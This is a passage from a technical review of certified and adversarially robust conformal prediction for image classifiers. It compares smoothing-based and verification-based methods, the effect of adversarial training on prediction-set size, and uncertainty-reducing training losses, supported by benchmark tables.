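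With 10,000 copies on CIFAR-10, CAS sets stayed small on average at radii where RSCP with a comparable correction returned nearly all ten labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later measured CAS with 2,000 copies and HPS. At a radius of 0.12, its sets averaged 1.84 labels with noise of σ = 0.12 and 2.18 with σ = 0.25.

### Counting copies instead of averaging scores

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, records only whether a label's score on each noisy copy is at or below a cut-off τ. If it is, the copy passes for that label. The method has four steps, described here with the 60% share they used for images.

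1. For each calibration image, find the lowest cut-off at which 60% of its noisy copies pass for the true label.
2. Sort these cut-offs and take the one at the usual 90% position as τ. For a new clean image, the true label then passes on at least 60% of copies with probability 90%.
3. Compute how far an attack could reduce a share of 60%. For Gaussian noise the answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − ε/σ), which is 40% when ε/σ is 0.5, 23% when it is 1, and 4% when it is 2.
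4. For a new image, include every label that passes on at least this reduced share of its copies.

Step 3 uses a binary certificate, a lower bound on the probability of a yes-or-no outcome under attack. BinCP computes it once, for the value 0.6, and uses the result for every image and label.

Counting also reduces the sampling correction. The number of copies that pass follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson interval gives an exact confidence bound. If a label passes on none of 150 copies, its true share is at most 4.5% by Clopper–Pearson with 99.9% confidence, compared with 15.2% by Hoeffding's inequality. Most wrong labels pass on few copies, so the correction shrinks most for the labels that should be excluded. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that about 150 copies were enough for small sets on CIFAR-10, while the CAS sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. On ImageNet,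 the correction made little difference to the size of BinCP's sets.

BinCP is also less sensitive than CAS to a mismatch between training noise and prediction noise. With a CIFAR-10 model trained at σ = 0.12 and smoothed at σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels at a radius of only 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.9 on average. But a better bound can't make up for prediction noise far above the training level. Smoothing the same model at σ = 0.5 raised BinCP's average to 8.8, close to the 9 labels of the weighted coin.

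### A single noisy copy

RCP1 (Zargarbashi et al., 2025) removes the sampling correction. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. It never estimates an average over the noise, so it has no estimation error to correct.

For Gaussian noise, a coverage target of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε/σ) on clean images guarantees 90% coverage under attack. The target is 96.3% when ε/σ = 0.5 and 98.9% when ε/σ = 1.

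The proof applies the binary certificate to the event that the set contains the true label. Write β for the probability of this event for one clean image, over the random noise on that image. An attack can lower β to no less than

c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ).

Different images have different values of β, and only their average is known. Assuming that every image has the average value is safe because c is convex, so the average of c(β) is at least c of the average. For example, if half the images have β = 0.99 and the other half have β = 0.81, the average is 0.90. With ε/σ = 0.5, the two values fall to 0.966 and 0.647 at worst, which average 0.807. If every image had β = 0.90, the worst case would be lower, at 0.783.

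RCP1's guarantee is an average over the noise as well as over images. Unlike the earlier methods, RCP1 does not protect every label in the clean image's ordinary set. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break its coverage, so the user has to draw fresh noise and keep it hidden from the attacker.

RCP1 also needs more calibration images as ε/σ grows. At ε/σ = 2, the target is 99.95%, so with fewer than about 1,900 calibration images the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. BinCP worked at the same ratio on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 250 calibration images.

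Zargarbashi and colleagues report that RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 70 to 110 copies. RCP1 needs fewer passes through the network, so a user can switch to a larger and more accurate network. On ImageNet, this gave smaller sets for the same computing time. Zargarbashi and colleagues do not present RCP1 as the best choice when computation is unlimited.

### Bounds from the network itself

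Smoothing treats the network as a black box and needs a model that tolerates noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, by Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, avoids noise by using neural network verification. A verifier takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for any change to the image within that radius. A simple verifier passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Exact bounds take too long to compute for large networks, and faster methods give valid but loose bounds.

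VRCP has two versions. VRCP–I runs the verifier on the test image to find the lowest score each label could have within the radius, and includes the label if that score is at or below the ordinary threshold. VRCP–C runs the verifier on the calibration images and sets the threshold from their highest possible scores, as CAS does at calibration. A test image then needs only one ordinary pass through the network.

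VRCP–I gave smaller sets in all the image experiments, for example 4.45 labels compared with 5.02 on CIFAR-10. It also lets the user choose a different radius for each test image without recalibrating. Verification took about half a second per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, while computing the smoothed scores took 0.09 seconds per image on both datasets.

The base models were small convolutional networks, with 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. The radii were also tiny. The CIFAR-10 figures above are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Rounding those values to the usual 256 levels typically changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06, twice that radius.

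BinCP's prediction sets averaged 1.48 labels on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.06. This is less than a third of VRCP–I's average at half the radius, and below the 1.72 labels that ordinary conformal prediction gave on Jeary and colleagues' network. A weaker base model therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

Jeary and colleagues also tested PTT on their CIFAR-10 network. With 1,024 noisy copies of each image and a radius of 0.03, the prediction sets averaged 8.4 labels. Yan and colleagues had reported an average of 1.95 with the same number of copies at four times the radius. However, Jeary and colleagues' network had not been trained on noisy images, so their PTT result mainly shows how smoothing performs on an unsuitable model.

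Verification has the advantage of working with norms other than ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, VRCP–I averaged 2.26 labels on CIFAR-10. These images are small enough that an ℓ2 certificate can also cover every such attack. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 0.001 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.055, which is within the 0.06 radius at which BinCP's sets averaged 1.48 labels.

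Verification should work better on networks whose outputs change slowly with the input. Jeary and colleagues expect adversarial training to tighten their bounds, but they did not use it, arguing that the attack radius is unknown at training time. Massena and colleagues' lip-rcp builds a limit on sensitivity to the input into the network itself, which requires training a new network.

### The sizes side by side

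The table lists certified set sizes at a 90% target, all with HPS. "Noise" is the smoothing σ. The last column divides the certified size by the ordinary size on the same base model, where both were measured.

| Method | Dataset | Norm and radius | Base model and noise | Noisy copies | Certified size | Ordinary size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.125 | ResNet-110, 0.25 | 256 | 2.29 | 1.47 | 1.6 |
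| PTT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.125 | ResNet-110, 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.2 |
| PTT | CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.125 | ResNet-110, 0.25 | 1,024 | 12.4 | – | – |
| PTT and Bernstein | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.25 | ResNet-50, 0.5 | 1,024 | 10.3 | – | – |
| CAS | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.12 | ResNet-110, 0.12 | 2,000 | 1.84 | – | – |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.12 | ResNet-110, 0.12 | 2,000 | 1.67 | – | – |
| CAS | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ResNet-110, 0.5 | 2,000 | 4.22 | – | – |
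| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ResNet-110, 0.25 | 2,000 | 3.48 | – | – |
| VRCP–I | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.03 | small CNN | none | 4.45 | 1.72 | 2.6 |
| VRCP–I | CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.02 | small CNN | none | 22.5 | 6.70 | 3.4 |
| VRCP–I | TinyImageNet (200 classes) | ℓ2, 0.02 | small CNN | none | 72.5 | 38.2 | 1.9 |
| VRCP–I | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.001 | small CNN | none | 2.26 | 1.74 | 1.3 |

The ratios for PTT and VRCP use different baselines. For PTT, the ordinary size already includes the increase from smoothing and from training on noisy images. The two PTT ratios rise to 2.3 and 1.8 when measured against the estimate of about 1.0 label for a CIFAR-10 model trained on clean images. For VRCP, the ordinary sizes come from attacked images, on which coverage was between 87% and 89%, below the target. VRCP's radii are also too small to compare with the other rows.

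Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran CAS and BinCP on the same networks with the same calibration procedure, so the two methods can be compared directly. BinCP gave smaller sets at every radius in their CIFAR-10 tables, except in a few settings where both methods returned every label.

The ranking of BinCP and PTT is less clear. The published results slightly favour PTT: with σ = 0.25 and about 2,000 copies, the average set sizes are 1.95 for BinCP at a radius of 0.12 and 1.87 for PTT at 0.125. But Yan and colleagues used 5,250 labelled images for calibration and the rank transformation, many more than BinCP used. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reran PTT with about 380 labelled images and found that BinCP's sets were smaller. They also applied BinCP to the PTT score, which helped slightly at larger radii. PTT may well be competitive when labelled data are plentiful, but nobody has shown this with a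 matched comparison.

### Growth with the radius

Sets grow considerably when the ℓ2 radius rises from the 0.125 used in early work to the 0.5 common in work on adversarial defence. The next table gives Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's measurements on CIFAR-10 with HPS, 2,000 copies and a 90% target. Each model was trained at the noise level used for smoothing.

| Radius | BinCP, σ = 0.12 | BinCP, σ = 0.25 | BinCP, σ = 0.5 | CAS, σ = 0.25 | CAS, σ = 0.5 |
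|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.48 | 1.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 | 2.77 |
| 0.12 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2.56 | 2.18 | 2.95 |
| 0.18 | 1.95 | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 3.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | 2.39 | 2.84 | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| 0.37 | – | 2.86 | 3.18 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.50 | – | 3.48 | 3.52 | 7.82 | 4.22 |
| 0.75 | – | – | 4.29 | – | 5.71 |

With the best noise level for each radius, BinCP's average set size roughly doubles, from 1.67 labels at radius 0.12 to 3.48 at radius 0.5. Low noise works best at small radii because the model stays accurate. At larger radii, low noise makes the ratio of radius to noise level (ε/σ) too large, and the sets suddenly grow toward the full label set.

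The sudden jump occurs because shares are estimated from a finite sample. With σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.37, an attack could reduce BinCP's share of 60% to 0.23%. At 99.9% confidence, a label that passes on none of 2,000 copies can still have a true share of 0.35%, which is above 0.23%, so BinCP cannot exclude even that label. In the matching experiments with APS, BinCP's sets contained all ten labels from this radius upward. CAS's sets become large earlier. At σ = 0.25, they grow from an average of 3.87 labels at a radius of 0.37 to 7.82 at a radius of 0.5.

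Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tables don't include a radius of zero, but Yan and colleagues measured a set size of 1.48 labels at σ = 0.25, using ResNet-110 weights from the same source, the smoothed score and the ordinary threshold. BinCP's sets are about 1.3 times that size at a radius of 0.12, 1.6 times at 0.25 and 2.4 times at 0.5. These ratios are approximate because the calibration sets differed in size. At 0.5, BinCP's sets are about 3.5 times as large as those from a model trained on clean images.

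At a radius of 0.5, BinCP's sets contained the true label on 98.9% of clean images, far above the 90% target. Requiring 95% coverage under attack makes the sets larger. BinCP's best average size at this radius is then 4.51 labels, compared with 6.44 for CAS.

The older methods produced much larger sets at a radius of 0.5. RSCP averaged 5.8 labels without a valid certificate, and RSCP+ returned all ten. PTT with the Bernstein bound averaged 2.15 labels at a radius of 0.125, 3.27 at 0.25 and 5.56 at 0.5. Part of the gap between 5.56 and BinCP's 3.48 comes from the experimental setup, since Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and set σ to twice the radius, or 1 at a radius of 0.5. The set sizes reported from 2022 to 2024, especially the full sets from RSCP+, are therefore a poor guide to the sizes that certification produces now.

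Even the 2025 results are well below what is needed to cover the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every change to a CIFAR-10 image within that ℓ∞ radius, more than twice the largest radius in the table. Keeping ε/σ at 2 would then require noise of σ = 0.87, and at σ = 1 the ResNet-110 classified only 48% of noisy images correctly.

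## What adversarial training does to set size

Adversarial training makes prediction sets much smaller under attack and somewhat larger on clean images. The evidence comes from attacked calibration, so the results are not certified. Most of it comes from two groups, and some of their figures are hard to interpret because the attacks were weak or coverage was above the target.

### Smaller sets under attack

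Liu and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They trained it further at 8/255, using ten-step PGD, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (photographs in 257 classes) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). They used APS with a 90% coverage target and applied the same attack to the calibration and test images. They averaged each result over 15 trials, from three training runs and five random splits of the test data.

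Under PGD-100 attacks at 8/255, normally trained models produced sets of nearly all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100, about as uninformative as the weighted coin's. After adversarial training, the sets averaged 3.1 and 23.8 labels, with coverage just above 90%. Adversarially trained models averaged 43.2 labels on Caltech-256 and 37.4 on CUB-200, a little under a fifth of the labels in each case.

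Liu and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs adversarial training to be useful under attack. Their results support this for APS and RAPS, which both gave nearly full sets with ordinary training. Their evidence is weaker for RSCP, which they also tested with ordinary training, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. BinCP's certified sets at that radius were far from full when the model was trained on noisy images.

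A stronger attack still makes the sets grow quickly. Liu and colleagues tested their adversarially trained Caltech-256 model with PGD-100 at four radii. Coverage stayed between 89.7% and 92.7%.

| Attack radius | Average set size | Share of the 257 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 21.9 | 9% |
| 8/255 | 43.2 | 17% |
| 12/255 | 78.8 | 31% |
| 16/255 | 136.9 | 53% |

The starting model probably matters too. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, and its sets averaged 33.4 labels, compared with 23.8 for the model pretrained on ImageNet. The training schedule and the amount of training data also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

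### One-step attacks and misleadingly small sets

Qian and Xing varied the radius of adversarial training from 0 (ordinary training) to 16/255. They trained a ResNet-50d and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the HPS score and generated attacks with one-step FGSM for training, calibration and testing. The table gives average set sizes with calibration and test attacks both at 8/255. Coverage was between 89% and 92% throughout.

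| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.95 | 4.75 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 166 | 179 | 187 | 192 | 193 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 7.97 | 4.38 | 2.71 | 1.11 | 1.46 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 17.1 | 4.90 | 3.11 | 3.46 |
| ViT, TinyImageNet | 160 | 137 | 178 | 136 | 133 |

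The smallest sets came from the ViTs trained at high radii, and their size is almost certainly misleading. With the threshold still set at 8/255, the ViT trained at 12/255 on CIFAR-10 had only 70.7% coverage when the test attack was weakened to 2/255. Coverage rose to 90% at 8/255 and 92% at 14/255, although a stronger attack should make the true label harder to find and so lower coverage.

A likely explanation is catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training. The model learns to exploit the pattern that FGSM adds to an image, so it does well on FGSM images but usually fails against PGD. Coverage rises similarly for the ViTs trained at 8/255 or more on CIFAR-100 and the ViT trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. An average set size of 1.11 labels under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that the sets would stay small under a better attack.

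Neither the ViTs trained at 4/255 nor the ResNets show this pattern on either CIFAR dataset. Their sets also shrank, by about a third for the ResNets and by more for the ViTs. Liu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The ResNet improvement is smaller than theirs partly because FGSM is too weak to break an ordinary model completely, which leaves the baseline at 7 labels on CIFAR-10 instead of nearly 10.

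TinyImageNet is an exception. Qian and Xing's text includes it among the datasets where adversarial training substantially reduced set size, but the ResNet's sets grew at every training strength, and at 8/255 and above they were larger than the weighted coin's 180 labels. The ViT's sets shrank at three strengths and grew at the fourth. The network may have been unable to learn 200 classes under attack. Even on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 classified only about 45% of its training images correctly under attack after 60 epochs.

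Qian and Xing also report results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training reduced the ResNet's average set size from 8.3 labels to 0.9. However, the ordinary model's sets contained most of the ten digits, and its coverage hardly changed between test attacks of 2/255 and 14/255. This suggests it never learned to recognise digits, in which case the ninefold reduction is mostly due to a failed baseline. One of the ViT runs on MNIST is recorded with zero coverage and zero set size, so it adds no evidence.

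### A theorem about set size

Qian and Xing offer a theorem for HPS with K labels to explain why adversarial training shrinks the sets. In it, P is the probability the model assigns to the true label, and c is the cut-off, the lowest probability at which a label enters the set.

The wrong labels share the remaining probability, 1 − P. The proof assumes that every way of dividing it among the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely. A particular wrong label then reaches the cut-off with probability (1 − r)^(K−2), where r = c/(1 − P). Adding up over the wrong labels gives

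expected set size ≤ coverage + (K − 1) × (1 − r)^(K−2).

Suppose an ordinary ten-class model under attack gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and has a cut-off of 0.05. Then r is 0.056, and the formula gives 5.7 wrong labels. If adversarial training raises the true label's probability to 0.4 and the cut-off to 0.2, r rises to 0.33 and the number of wrong labels falls to 0.35.

The preprint gets this relationship backwards in two places. It states that the bound rises with r, but (1 − r)^(K−2) falls as r rises. It also states that adversarial training lowers r, but by its own argument, adversarial training raises both P and c, each of which raises r. The appendix describes this inequality correctly in words but prints it backwards. The two errors cancel, so the conclusion that adversarial training lowers the bound still holds.

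But the proof does not show that adversarial training raises P and c. Qian and Xing base that claim on an earlier result about the accuracy of two-layer networks under attack, and assert that the inequality holds in general. The assumption about wrong labels is also doubtful, because an attack often moves probability to one or two similar labels, such as from cat to dog. On TinyImageNet the ResNet's sets grew at almost unchanged coverage, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed there. Qian and Xing still say in the abstract of their ICML 2026 version that adversarial training gives tighter sets. The theorem is best read as describing when the sets shrink, and the case that they usually do depends on experiments.

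### Why AutoAttack can give smaller sets than PGD

AutoAttack is usually considered a stronger attack than PGD-100, and it caused more errors in Liu and colleagues' models. On CIFAR-100, their plain adversarially trained model ranked the true label first on 28.5% of images under PGD-100 and 24.9% under AutoAttack. Yet AutoAttack led to much smaller sets. The table gives the average set size for plain adversarial training, with coverage in brackets.

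| Dataset | Clean images | AutoAttack | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.62 (97.4%) | 2.54 (93.3%) | 3.10 (90.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.19 (93.3%) | 14.3 (92.0%) | 23.8 (90.5%) |
| Caltech-256 | 13.9 (95.6%) | 23.7 (94.4%) | 43.2 (91.4%) |
| CUB-200 | 8.45 (92.9%) | 17.8 (91.9%) | 37.4 (90.3%) |

Liu and colleagues note the reversal but don't explain it. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack leaves many images unaltered. It is designed to count how many images an attacker can get misclassified, so its standard program skips images that the model already gets wrong. If all four of its attacks fail on an image, the program returns the original. PGD-100 alters every image to lower the true label's probability, and it continues even if the model is already wrong.

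If Liu and colleagues used the standard AutoAttack program, the share of altered images equals clean accuracy minus accuracy under AutoAttack. This is 42% on CIFAR-10 (89.8% minus 47.8%) and 44% on CIFAR-100. More than half of the "attacked" images in each dataset would then be unaltered, which would explain why the AutoAttack set sizes all lie between the clean sizes and the PGD sizes.

AutoAttack's altered images may also be easier for conformal prediction than PGD's. AutoAttack succeeds as soon as one wrong label becomes more probable than the true one. Suppose the true label is cat, and AutoAttack leaves the image with probabilities of 0.41 for fox and 0.40 for cat. With u = 0.5, the APS score of cat is 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.61. If PGD pushes the same image to 0.80 for fox, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the score is 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.925. When many calibration images have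 scores that high, the threshold rises and the sets grow for every image.

The PGD results are therefore a better guide to the size of robust sets than the 2.5 and 14.3 labels found with AutoAttack. A threshold set on AutoAttack images would probably give less than 90% coverage against PGD-100, because PGD tends to raise the true label's score further.

PGD-100 is not designed to increase set size either. Liu and colleagues tried an attack that maximises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the labels. On CIFAR-100 it gave almost exactly the same set sizes as PGD-100, with 23.8 labels for plain adversarial training and 27.7 for TRADES. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called OPSA, which causes more uncertainty than the attacks it was compared with, across several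 defences. An attacker may therefore be able to make the sets larger than they are under PGD.

### TRADES and MART

The choice of attack also changes which kind of adversarial training looks best. The next table compares average set sizes for plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Liu and colleagues did not report PGD-100 sizes for MART.

| Dataset | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack | Plain, PGD-100 | TRADES, PGD-100 |
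|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| CUB-200 | 17.8 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 52.2 |

MART is the clearest example of a more accurate model having larger prediction sets. Under AutoAttack, it had both higher top-1 accuracy and larger sets than plain adversarial training on all four datasets. Its coverage was also 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher, which accounts for part of the extra size. But higher coverage is unlikely to explain the increase from 17.8 to 25.0 labels on CUB-200, where coverage differed by less than half a percentage point.

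Liu and colleagues say that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets. In their results, TRADES gave larger sets than plain training on all four datasets under PGD-100, but smaller sets on three of the four under AutoAttack. Some of these differences are small. On Caltech-256, for example, the difference was smaller than the variation between trials under both attacks. The reversal is clearest on CIFAR-100, where TRADES reduced the average set size by 2.1 labels under AutoAttack and increased it by 3.8 under PGD-100.

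Unaltered images may explain part of the reversal. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points for TRADES and 44 for plain training, so the standard program would have altered fewer images for TRADES. This can't be the whole explanation, because AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 32 points for MART, whose sets were the largest of the three. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger sets to less concentrated predictions, which give more labels a moderate probability. A high threshold, like the one PGD-100 produces, would bring more of those labels into the set.

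The PGD-100 comparison is more informative for choosing a training method, because the attack alters every image and coverage was nearly equal for plain adversarial training and TRADES. The largest difference was 0.5 percentage points, on Caltech-256. On that evidence, plain adversarial training is the better choice for small sets, most clearly on CUB-200.

### Larger sets on clean images

A deployed classifier may receive mostly clean images, so it also matters how much adversarial training enlarges the prediction sets for those images. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, sets for clean images averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. With plain adversarial training, they averaged 1.62 and 6.19.

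These increases do not measure the cost at equal coverage. The adversarially trained models had 97.4% coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images and 93.3% on clean CIFAR-100 images, both above the 90% target. Setting the threshold on attacked images would raise coverage on clean ones, because attacks raise the scores that determine the threshold. But Liu and colleagues do not state which calibration images they used for the clean results.

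High coverage alone doesn't prove that the threshold came from attacked images. Under AutoAttack, coverage on CIFAR-10 was 93.3% even though the calibration and test images were attacked in the same way. With 2,000 calibration images and no tied scores, the expected coverage is at most 90.05%, so something else must have raised it.

One possible explanation for the high clean coverage is a rule against empty sets, which could produce it even if the threshold came from clean images. APS can return an empty set when the model is very confident, because the top label's score can exceed the threshold. Some implementations then add the top label, which raises coverage whenever that label is correct. The effect would be largest on clean images, smaller under AutoAttack and almost absent under PGD-100, where few images keep a confident and correct top label. Coverage follows this order on all four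 datasets.

Coverage beyond what the user requested, whatever its cause, probably explains most of the increase in set size on CIFAR-10, from 1.03 to 1.62 labels. The adversarially trained model ranked the true label first on 89.8% of clean images, so returning only its top label would have given almost 90% coverage.

On CIFAR-100, the model classified only 68.9% of clean images correctly, so reaching 90% coverage requires including labels below its top choice for many images. Some of the increase from 2.39 to 6.19 labels would therefore very likely remain if coverage were exactly 90%. How much would remain is unclear, because the last few points of coverage tend to need the most labels.

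On clean images, TRADES produced larger prediction sets than plain adversarial training on all four datasets. Its sets averaged 8.17 labels on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.19, and 14.2 on CUB-200, compared with 8.45. Its coverage was also lower on all four, so the difference in set size would be larger at equal coverage.

Qian and Xing's measurements show that a threshold set for strong attacks can keep prediction sets large even when the actual attack is weak. With calibration at 8/255, their ResNet trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 4.56 labels per set under a test attack of 2/255, almost the same as the 4.58 under the full 8/255. Coverage was 92.9% under the weaker attack, compared with 90.3% under the full one.

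### Adaptivity

If adversarial training makes a model less confident on every image, easy images may get larger sets than necessary while the sets for hard images still omit the true label. This worry is plausible, but direct measurements for adversarially trained models seem scarce. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qian and Xing report coverage separately for small and large sets, for easy and hard images, or for individual classes.

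Qian and Xing's results do allow an indirect check, since a stronger attack makes an image harder to classify. An adaptive method would then produce larger sets and keep coverage fairly steady. The next table shows the results for their ResNets as the test attack rose from 2/255 to 14/255 with the threshold fixed.

| Dataset | Training | Size at 2/255 | Size at 14/255 | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 14/255 |
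|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.93 | 6.98 | 94.4% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 82.2 | 70.5 | 96.8% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 93.8% | 88.2% |

None of the models adapted well. The adversarially trained models kept nearly the same set size while coverage fell by about 6 percentage points. The ordinary model did worse on CIFAR-100. Its sets shrank as the attack got stronger, and its coverage fell by almost 16 points. By this measure, adversarial training did not reduce adaptivity and may have improved it.

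The check has two weaknesses. It uses HPS, which often adapts poorly even without attacks. It also compares averages at different attack strengths, which could hide large differences between images at the same strength.

Uneven coverage across classes is another possible problem. Suppose nine of ten equally common classes have 92% coverage and the tenth has 72%. Overall coverage is still 90%, but an attacker who targets the tenth class succeeds far more often. Liu and colleagues tested Fair-AT, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to classes with high error rates to make robustness more even across classes. Its average set sizes were within about one standard deviation of those from plain adversarial training under both attacks. Liu and colleagues do not break down these results by class, so Fair-AT may have made coverage more even without changing the average size.

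A direct test would have to group images by difficulty, and the grouping can distort the result. Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, point out that difficulty groups often differ greatly in size, which makes the estimates of coverage and set size inaccurate. They propose measures that use balanced groups and test them on ImageNet and on a medical task, predicting visual acuity.

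An ordinary model and an adversarially trained one may sort the same images differently if each model's own predictions determine which images count as hard. A fair comparison would use the same difficulty groups for both models and calibrate both to the same overall coverage. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that adversarial training makes prediction sets less adaptive is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence.

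## Losses that sharpen predictions and weight examples by rank

Liu and colleagues changed the loss in adversarial training so that it targets set size as well as errors. Their method, uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR), has three variants. With the best variant for each dataset, the average set size under PGD-100 fell by 2% on CIFAR-10, 7% on CIFAR-100, 11% on CUB-200 and 18% on Caltech-256, at close to 90% coverage. The experiments support the method better than the accompanying theorem does.

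### Rank and entropy

Top-1 accuracy counts only the images where the true label ranks first. To cover 90% of images, a method also needs the true label to rank high on most of the remaining images. Suppose two ten-class models both rank the true label first on half of the attacked images.

| Rank of the true label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% |
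| 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% |
| 6 | 2% | 5% |
| 7 to 10 | 0% | 10% |

Model A reaches 90% coverage by returning the top three labels for every image, while model B needs the top six. A model with only 45% top-1 accuracy could also reach 90% coverage with three labels if the true label ranked second on 30% of images and third on 15%.

Liu and colleagues identify the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the other cause. This entropy was higher under attack for TRADES and MART than for plain adversarial training, but these methods also change the ranks, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

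Temperature scaling changes how sharp a model's probabilities are without changing how the labels rank. It divides the model's logits, the raw outputs that become probabilities, by a constant T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, applied it to six normally trained networks on clean images, choosing T to make each model's confidence match its accuracy. This T was above 1 for all six. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average APS set grew from 5.31 labels to 9.14, while the average HPS set shrank slightly, from 1.62 to 1.57.

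Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, also tested sharper predictions. With a VGG16 network on ImageNet, lowering the temperature T from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from about 20 labels to 5. At extremely low temperatures the sets grew again, because the computer rounded the smallest probabilities to zero.

Entropy therefore matters a great deal for APS and much less for HPS. Liu and colleagues measured AT-UR with APS, so the benefit of sharper predictions may not carry over to HPS. Sharpening may also make coverage less even across classes, since flatter predictions made it more even in Dabah and Tirer's experiment. For the ResNet-50 with APS, the 5% of classes farthest from the 90% target missed it by 12.6 percentage points on average before temperature scaling and by 9.0 afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't report coverage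 by class, so it is unclear whether AT-UR has this effect.

### The AT-UR losses

All three variants compute the loss on attacked training images, as plain adversarial training does. AT-EM adds an entropy penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p_y + 0.3 × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

Here p_y is the probability of the true label, and the sum runs over all labels. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 on CIFAR-100 and then used 0.3 on every dataset.

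The effect is easy to work out when there are only two labels. Cross-entropy pushes the true label's logit up with a gradient of size 1 − p_y. The penalty multiplies this gradient by

1 + 0.3 × p_y × ln(p_y / (1 − p_y)).

The factor is 1.59 when the true label has a probability of 0.9, 1 at 0.5, and 0.92 at 0.2. The penalty mainly makes correct predictions more confident and slightly slows the correction of wrong ones. With more labels, it can also raise the probability of a wrong label that already has the highest probability, because the penalty does not depend on which label is true.

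Liu and colleagues apply temperature scaling before they compute APS scores. If AT-EM had only multiplied every logit by the same constant, temperature scaling would have undone the change exactly. Any gain from AT-EM must therefore come from a less uniform change, such as better ranking or sharper predictions on some images but not others.

AT-Beta leaves the entropy alone and multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a weight that depends on the rank of its true label:

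weight = 1 + C × z^(a−1) × (1−z)^(b−1), where z = (rank − 1) / K.

K is the number of labels. The part after "1 +" is the density of a Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, and the constant C makes the area under the density curve equal 1. Liu and colleagues set a = 1.1 and mostly used b between 3 and 5. With 100 labels, the weights are as follows.

| Rank of the true label | Weight with b = 5 | Weight with b = 3 |
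|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
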